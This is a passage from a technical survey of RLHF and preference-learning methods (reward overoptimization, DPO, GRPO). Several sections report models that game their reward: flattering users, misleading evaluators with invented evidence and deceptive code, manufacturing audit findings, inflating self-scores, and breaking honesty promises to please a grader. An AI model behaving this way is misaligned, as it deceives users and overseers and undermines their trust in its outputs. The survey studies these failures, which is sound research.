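Independent errors can't produce a peak. In the example with normal distributions, half of every gain in score was real, however hard the program searched. More generally, the share of a gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Gao and colleagues connect this kind of loss with *a*, the part of the law that stays positive.

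They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer is usually the better one in the comparisons. The reward model learns to favour length, which is correct for answers of 50 to 200 words. The policy then starts producing 800-word answers, where extra length doesn't help or even does harm, but the reward model's score keeps rising. A larger reward model may extrapolate better, which would explain why b falls with size.

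### Length

Length is the best documented of these features. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have wanted short ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the fine-tuned model. Some of that improvement was no doubt real, since a fuller answer is often more useful. But much of what looked like learning from preferences required no information about the answers' content.

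*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the obvious fix, a length penalty, in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The penalty changed how much quality the policy gained for a given divergence, but quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Removing one easy feature apparently leaves the policy free to exploit others. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

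### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a large set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it. The comparisons also rewarded truthfulness, so training on them encourages both agreement and truthfulness, and the result depends on which features a policy can increase more easily.

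On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

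The new version had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favorable results. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured the same approval that the policy had learned to win.

### Answers that convince without being right

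Users can notice flattery, but when evaluators can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they reward the policy for making wrong answers look right. In a simple case from 2017, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in text. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether a computer program or an answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Standard RLHF made the responses more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong responses as correct rose after RLHF by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

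On the reading questions, the policies learned to defend wrong answers with coherent arguments based on invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their faulty programs more often passed the tests that evaluators thought of running, and the code was harder to read. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. Experts with a whole day might not have been fooled, but the evaluators had little time, as paid labellers usually do.

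Policies can also exploit automatic evaluators. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. Rosu and Wang then planted a behaviour in each model, so that the right answer was known, and rewarded the auditor for identifying it. The auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

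In the extreme case, the policy and the evaluator are the same network. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. Sixty runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one announced that its answer was "a full Band 10/10". The model already rated its answers highly before training, when it gave a single clear number 71 times and 42 of those were a 9.

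### Fresh comparisons and better questions

The oldest remedy is to collect new judgements on the current policy's responses, as the Atari raters did. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this could help, assuming that every new reward model had the same a and b and that the distances d added up. Under these assumptions, splitting a given d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds b d log k to the true reward.

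With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a single reward model gives 1.48 at d = 7.4. Four reward models, each used for a quarter of the distance, would give 3.53. The total grows without limit as the stages get shorter, but the formula breaks down at short distances, so the real gain must be smaller at some point. The calculation also assumes that people can still judge the improved responses. If evaluators fall for convincing wrong answers, collecting more of their comparisons would teach the reward model the same mistake again.

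The form of the question put to a judge can matter more than the number of answers it gives. Rosu and Wang got better results when the judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each one alone. They also had to include models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise an auditor that always reports finding something would not be penalized for false alarms. When these models made up half of the training cases, a small Claude model scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it almost never raised a false alarm.

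### Several reward models at once

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistake may get a low score from another. The 2017 system averaged three networks, but an average can still be too high when only one network overrates a response. Suppose four networks give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 and another response scores of 0, 1, 4 and 5. The second has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. A more cautious method is to use the lowest score, which favors the first response by 1.9 to 0, or to subtract a penalty when the networks disagree.

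Cautious scoring with several small reward models reduced overoptimisation and gave better policies in a version of Gao's set-up where a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Using several small models can take less compute than pretraining one larger model.

An ensemble of reward models fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better if their members came from separate pretraining runs than if they differed only in the later training on comparisons. But even separately pretrained networks shared errors that policies learned to exploit. For example, if every network learns from labellers who like long answers, they will all score long answers highly.

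### When a KL penalty can't help

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the small reward model but no higher on the large one. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

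Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so the chance of a score above one million is one in 10¹². If the policy moves 0.1% of its probability to such responses, the KL divergence is only about 0.02, but the average score rises by at least 1,000. The other 99.9% of responses are unchanged, so quality has not improved.

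Now suppose the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, which shrinks much faster. Responses with a one-in-10¹² chance then score only about 28, and shifting the same probability to them, at the same divergence, raises the average score by about 0.03. In the heavy-tailed case, a higher t brings even more reward for even less divergence, so no value of β is large enough to prevent the shift.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in several open reward models. The score distributions appeared to have light tails, so the failure that heavy tails cause was probably not happening in those models. Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Since quality did fall in Gao's experiments, real reward models probably violate the independence condition.

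### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better one. Accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how much the scores vary among the responses that the policy is likely to write.

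Suppose a policy writes response A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, and their true qualities are 0, 0.6 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.02 and 1, which is the right order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which wrongly ranks B above C. Each response's preference changes by its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. With a step size of 1, the model that ranks correctly raises the average quality only from 0.304 to 0.306, because it gives the two common responses nearly the same score. The model that misranks B and C raises it to 0.376. Rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

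With enough training, the accurate reward model would give the better result, because it leads to C and the other leads to B. But every extra step moves the policy further from the reference model, and real training runs stop long before the optimum. Razin and colleagues confirmed in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. They also found that a reward model that works well for one policy can give nearly equal scores to everything another policy writes, a problem that can't be detected by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons.

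### Policies that model their grader

Gao and colleagues left out one further possibility, that a policy might work out how its evaluator judges and act on that knowledge. They thought their models were too weak to do this and expected that their scaling laws might break down once models could. In 2026 there was evidence that some models could do it.

A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developer's intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI. Their method has three steps:

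1. A language model writes thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals about a world in which, for example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second collection describes the reverse.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each collection, about 20 million tokens per copy. The documents describe only what is preferred, never how AI systems behave.
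3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

The researchers avoided the simpler approach of stating the preferences in the prompt because capable models tend to recognize such a prompt as a test. They made the two preferences conflict because, in early trials with only one, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

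They applied it to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed little.

A more serious test offered the model a choice between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

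| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, a measure that keeps results near 0% or 100% comparable. The model often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions of the early snapshot broke the promise less often than before. This general effect changes the absolute rates more than the gap between them.

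Training on cheating had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

Programs graded o3's outputs during training, so these results do not show that a policy trained on human preferences would learn the same habit. Højmark and colleagues do count a reward model as a grader, and suggest that a chat model might attend most to it in conversation. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a programmer who writes as vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found nothing. This was a course project on a different model and training run, so it does more to limit how far the o3 result extends than to contradict that result.

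### Which traits spread

If reinforcement learning favours some traits over others, it should be possible to predict which ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a formula from population genetics. In training with GRPO, the weight of a behaviour grows in each batch in proportion to

share of responses that show the behaviour × their average advantage

Suppose responses with the behaviour score one standard deviation higher than the rest. If 1% of responses show it, their average advantage is 0.99, and multiplying that by their share of responses gives about 0.01. If half of them show it, their average advantage falls to 0.5 because they have raised the overall average, but the product rises to 0.25. The behaviour spreads about 25 times as fast when half of responses show it as when 1% do.

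Several industry reports claim that supervised fine-tuning already determines most of a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. The Beam researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its later frequency, but that reinforcement learning could change it dramatically. The predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for the behaviour's advantage under the reward.

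The same argument can explain why a model might start reasoning about its grader at all. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, supposes that each response relies either on a skill specific to its task or on reasoning about what the grader rewards. Both can eventually earn full reward. A specific skill improves mainly with practice on its own task, but reasoning about graders may carry over from one task to many others. If it does, and if it starts with some advantage, adding more kinds of task makes it improve faster until it displaces the specific skills. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety this takes. Other general skills could benefit from variety too. One reader pointed out that arithmetic, for example, also works across many tasks.

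The model assumes that the two ways of solving a task never help each other and that every response clearly belongs to one group. Its author calls these assumptions unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs.

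## 2023–2026: Learning from preferences without a reward model

PPO training needs a separate reward model, a value network and a constant supply of new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can learn from the same preference comparisons without any of these. Its method, DPO, trains the policy almost the same way others had trained reward models. Liu and colleagues call such methods one-stage because they merge reward modelling and policy optimisation.

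### From the reward to the policy

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where ρ is the reference model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z is a sum over all possible responses, so it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

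r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log( π*(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) − β log( π*(B|x) / ρ(B|x) )

The missing zero point, which had let agents in Knox and Stone's grid collect praise in circles, is an advantage here.

DPO then replaces π* with π, the policy in training, and adjusts its weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If people preferred response w to response l,

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(w|x) / ρ(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / ρ(l|x) ) ] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

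Suppose the log ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the other. The model being trained is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred response, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the other. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The predicted probability that a person chooses the preferred response is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

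The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Its weight is β times the probability that the formula gives to the wrong choice, here 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every prediction is 50% and the weight is 0.05. If the two log ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.062. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

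They also proved that, under mild assumptions, a policy's log ratios can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy also serves as a reward model.

### Why this suits text

DPO's loss requires the exact probability of each response under two networks. A language model can compute this in a single pass over a finished text, which is much faster than generating the text token by token. DPO holds two networks in memory instead of PPO's four, and it generates no text during training.

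The same algebra would work for two runs of Mountain Car from the same starting state, because the car's movements are deterministic. It would fail on a grid where the marker sometimes slips, because the formula for the best policy would then require changing the chance of slipping, which no policy can do.

An untrained Mountain Car agent driving at random almost never reaches the flag within 200 steps, so people would almost always be comparing failures. They might prefer a car that rocked slightly higher, and DPO would make that movement more likely. But the agent doesn't drive during training, so it would never learn that rocking harder leads to the flag. A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, already writes some good responses, which people can pick out by comparing them. Not having to generate new samples also saves a lot of computation for a language model, but hardly any in Mountain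 Car.

### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. In one test, the policy had to write positive continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

On Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same policies summarized news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

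The results for conversation provide less evidence about PPO. The only PPO model in that test was publicly available and did no better than a pretrained model, so the researchers used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better. The researchers left open whether DPO would work in much larger models and whether it would suffer from reward overoptimisation. Later work confirmed that it does suffer from overoptimisation.

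### What the loss leaves open

The loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. In the worked pair, log ratios of −5 and −10 would give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though the preferred response would have only 1/148 of its original probability. When both responses become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and the comparison contains no information about those.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example. A reference model writes A and B equally often and never writes C. People compared only A with B, and preferred A. The DPO loss is as low as possible for a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time, and never writes B. PPO could not produce this policy, because the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

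The example depends on C having a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never gives to any text. If the probability were tiny instead, a reward model trained on the same comparison could also overrate C, and PPO could then exploit the mistake. In practice, PPO differs from DPO in generating responses during training, so the penalty applies when it drifts towards unfamiliar ones. In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

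Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, examined where the lost probability goes. They used DPO to train each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and allowed only one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% on average, and "Yes" became more likely.

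This happens because an update moves the network's internal state along the difference between its representations of "No" and "Never". These representations have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes an answer negative, and the remainder may fit "Yes" better than "No".

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. This worked better than a common remedy, adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred response.

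### Controlled comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the two methods on conversation and programming. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's conversational answers won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. The difference was far larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where a model could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten.

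| Training of a 34-billion-weight model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own programs | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After DPO, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have been quite unlike the programs the model itself wrote. PPO's reward came directly from test cases, so the result doesn't show how PPO would do with a learned reward model.

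PPO's success also depended on tuning. On introductory problems from another collection, a basic version with small batches lowered the share solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. DPO may therefore have outperformed PPO in some early comparisons because PPO was badly tuned.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained the same 13-billion-weight model with both methods on five sets of comparisons and averaged its scores over 11 tests. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points better at programming, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

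The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. The model's average score was 56.8 before this training. After DPO, it ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on which of 14 datasets was used. The best dataset contained comparisons based on language models' separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness. A team with little computing power could reasonably have chosen DPO and used the resources it saved to get better comparisons.

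### Training on the policy's own responses

PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of sampling during training. Later experiments kept the loss the same and changed only where the responses came from. Offline training uses a fixed set of response pairs, while online training generates new responses from the current policy and uses a model trained on the original preference data to label which is better. Online training therefore needs a separate model again, but it requires no new human judgements, unlike the online data collection of 2017 and 2019.

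In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training using IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log ratios widens, whereas IPO penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target. An 11-billion-weight model replaced human judges, as in Gao's experiments. Online training reached higher peak quality on all four datasets and generally produced better policies at the same KL divergence.

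Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- They saved everything the online policy had written, shuffled it and trained offline on the result. This policy saw the same responses as the online one but did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets.
- They trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. The responses were much better than those in the original data, yet the new policy improved only slightly on its starting point.
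- They increased the policy from 770 million to 11 billion weights. The gap narrowed, but slowly.

Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. A response is apparently most useful for training while the policy is still likely to write it. The shuffled data contained many suitable responses, but they came at the wrong points in training.

Tang and colleagues also tested how well a policy's log ratios predicted preferences. Offline policies were right 60% to 70% of the time and online policies about half the time or less, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Learning to rank a fixed set of texts evidently doesn't guarantee learning to write good ones.

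It is surprising that online training helps, because the reward model it uses learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy and adds no new information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that online and offline training have the same best policies if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

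Their experiments on Reddit summaries contradicted this. They used the same starting model, human comparisons, DPO loss and number of updates for both approaches. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. GPT-4o preferred the online policies' summaries. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons. Adding nearly twice as many further prompts made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come simply from more data.

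Swamy and colleagues suggest that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then has to search only among policies that do well under simple rules, while offline training searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than DPO policies did.

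In a maze, a reward model can learn what counts as success from only some of the routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall, each preferred to anything else. A program that learns a policy directly needs comparisons that settle which way to go in every cell. The researchers present their explanation as the one they failed to refute. It would not apply to tasks where judging a result is as hard as producing it.

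### How fresh the responses have to be

A compromise is to repeat DPO in rounds, with new responses and an updated reference model each time. Xu and colleagues tried this on a set of questions and answers labelled for safety. The model gave safe answers 86.7% of the time after one round and 99.9% after four, about the same as with PPO. But a separate scoring model still rated its answers much less helpful than PPO's.

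In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the program that generates responses received the policy's latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. They also tested GRPO, which needs no value network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Math500 and the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to general requests.

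| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, all responses from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

On mathematics, generating responses with weights up to 100 updates old did no harm. Programs can therefore write many responses in parallel without waiting for each training update. GRPO and online DPO performed similarly overall, though GRPO scored 54.3 to online DPO's 50.4 on another test of general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

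Training on fresh responses eased some of DPO's earlier difficulties. In the online runs on mathematics, the probability of preferred responses did not fall much, and adding an imitation term did not help. On general requests, however, answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers selected checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. Training only on general requests reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3 and slightly improved the results on general requests.

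### The first tokens

Online training addresses the mismatch between the training texts and what the policy writes. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss itself is also mismatched with generation. A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so each token counts equally. But a model is least certain at the start of a response, and a poor opening affects everything after it, as Ranzato and colleagues pointed out in 2015. In a long response, the many later tokens can outweigh the opening.

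Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. Cutting could make the preference label wrong, since the label was based on the complete responses. When the researchers had a model continue the shortened texts and a reward model score the results, the original ranking held in 91% to 98% of cases.

With DPO, this raised the AlpacaEval score of a model based on Mistral-7B from 12.9 to 24.7. It also helped SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward. An instruction-trained version of Llama 3 improved from 65.9 to 70.4 on AlpacaEval but fell from 36.3 to 29.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Its answers became about a fifth shorter, and its AlpacaEval score also fell when not adjusted for length. Part of the method's effect may therefore come from removing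 differences in length, which DPO can otherwise exploit. Shorter answers can't explain all of it, since the Mistral model's score rose even without the adjustment.

### What open recipes use

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model and comparisons generated by language models. A year later, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods. Developers can combine them by using DPO to learn from existing comparisons, which takes little compute, and then GRPO to train on tasks with checkable answers. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Olmo 3, an open model released in November 2025, training it with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

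## 2024–2026: Policy gradients without a value network

DPO needs no value network, but in its basic form it also does not train on the policy's own responses. In February 2024, two groups of researchers published methods that use reinforcement learning without a value network. Both methods generate several responses to each prompt and use the average score as the baseline, whereas PPO uses the value network's prediction.

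### The case for REINFORCE

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argued that PPO protects against training instability that language models mostly don't have. When an agent starts with random weights, its gradients are noisy and one large update can ruin the policy. PPO's value network reduces the noise and its clipping limits the size of each update, but wrong value predictions skew the gradients. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so destructive updates are much less likely. The paper attributed earlier failures of simple policy gradients on text to policies that started out random or weak.

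The simple method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It is the basic policy gradient, applied here to the whole response as a single action. Each response contributes

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. In the plainest version, b is the average of all rewards so far in training. The program keeps three models in memory instead of PPO's four.

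Ahmadian and colleagues first tested individual parts of PPO, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's collection of conversations. PPO's λ setting determines how much the advantages depend on value predictions for later tokens. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly raised the reward.

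They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and conversations. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts against a reference summary or, for conversations, against the response people preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Pythia-6.9B | Conversations, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
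| Leave-one-out, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Imitating the best of four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a value network | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE did at least as well as the token-level policy gradient, so treating each token as a separate action brought no benefit here. Leave-one-out, which the next part explains, also beat imitation of the best of four responses. Both methods generate the same number of responses, but imitation discards three. Imitation's reward also dropped much further than leave-one-out's when the researchers added large random errors to the scores, since an error can easily change which response scores highest.

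PPO's result on the Llama conversations looks like a failed run because its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. Tuning had improved PPO a lot in Xu's programming experiments, so the ten-point gap on summaries is probably a better guide to how the methods compare than the 32-point gap on conversations. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study whether the simpler methods exploit a reward model more or less than PPO does.

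### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A single average over all of training is a crude baseline. Some prompts are easier than others, and a reward model can add a different constant to its scores on each prompt. Every response to a generously scored prompt would then look better than expected. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this by using the other responses to the same prompt. With K responses, the advantage of response i is

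Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1.

| Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.67 | −2.67 | −1.41 |

Leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which, according to Lambert's book, keeps the gradient exactly right on average. Including that reward would scale every advantage by three-quarters, giving 2, 0, 0 and −2.

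The last column comes from group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The paper drops the value network because of its size and the difficulty of predicting the final score at every token. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

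In the example, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it are 4, 0, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and the best response has an advantage of 2/1.41 = 1.41. Some programs divide the sum of the squared differences by K − 1 instead of K, which would give an advantage of 1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

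GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. It keeps PPO's clipped probability ratio for each token and adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero under both methods. GRPO would divide zero by zero, so programs add a small constant to the standard deviation. The policy then learns nothing from the prompt, whether the four responses were all excellent or all terrible. With a random policy on Mountain Car, almost every group would consist of equal failures. Likewise, if a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain only successes.

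A group baseline also requires several attempts from the same starting point. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, but a physical robot cannot be returned to exactly the same state.

### Checked answers and learned scores

*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, even though its subject was mathematics. With 64 responses per question and a KL penalty of β = 0.04, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The researchers also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% of the earlier data.

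GRPO became widely known in 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned from problems with checkable answers. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of open models largely abandoned value networks after that.

When the score comes from a learned reward model, subtracting the average still works well, but dividing by the spread is riskier. A program that checks answers gives 0 or 1, so any difference within a group is a difference between right and wrong. A reward model might score four nearly identical responses 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as in the example above, although the differences may be only error. The leave-one-out advantages would be only 0.013, 0, 0 and −0.013.

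Wei and colleagues encountered this problem in simulated control tasks with continuous rewards, where the spread of rewards can differ between groups by orders of magnitude. They therefore left out the division in their main experiments on control tasks.

The KL penalty also matters more when the score comes from a reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule that checks the final answer, unlike a reward model, works as well on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. Developers who use such a rule can drop the penalty, which saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model.

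DeepSeek has also used GRPO beyond mathematics, as part of DeepSeek-V3's general training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising test scores, especially where few examples were available for supervised fine-tuning. Most research on GRPO's defects, however, uses tasks with checkable answers, which make it easier to separate a fault in the algorithm from a fault in the reward.

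### Bias from length and spread

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so a token in a long response counts for less than a token in a short one. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

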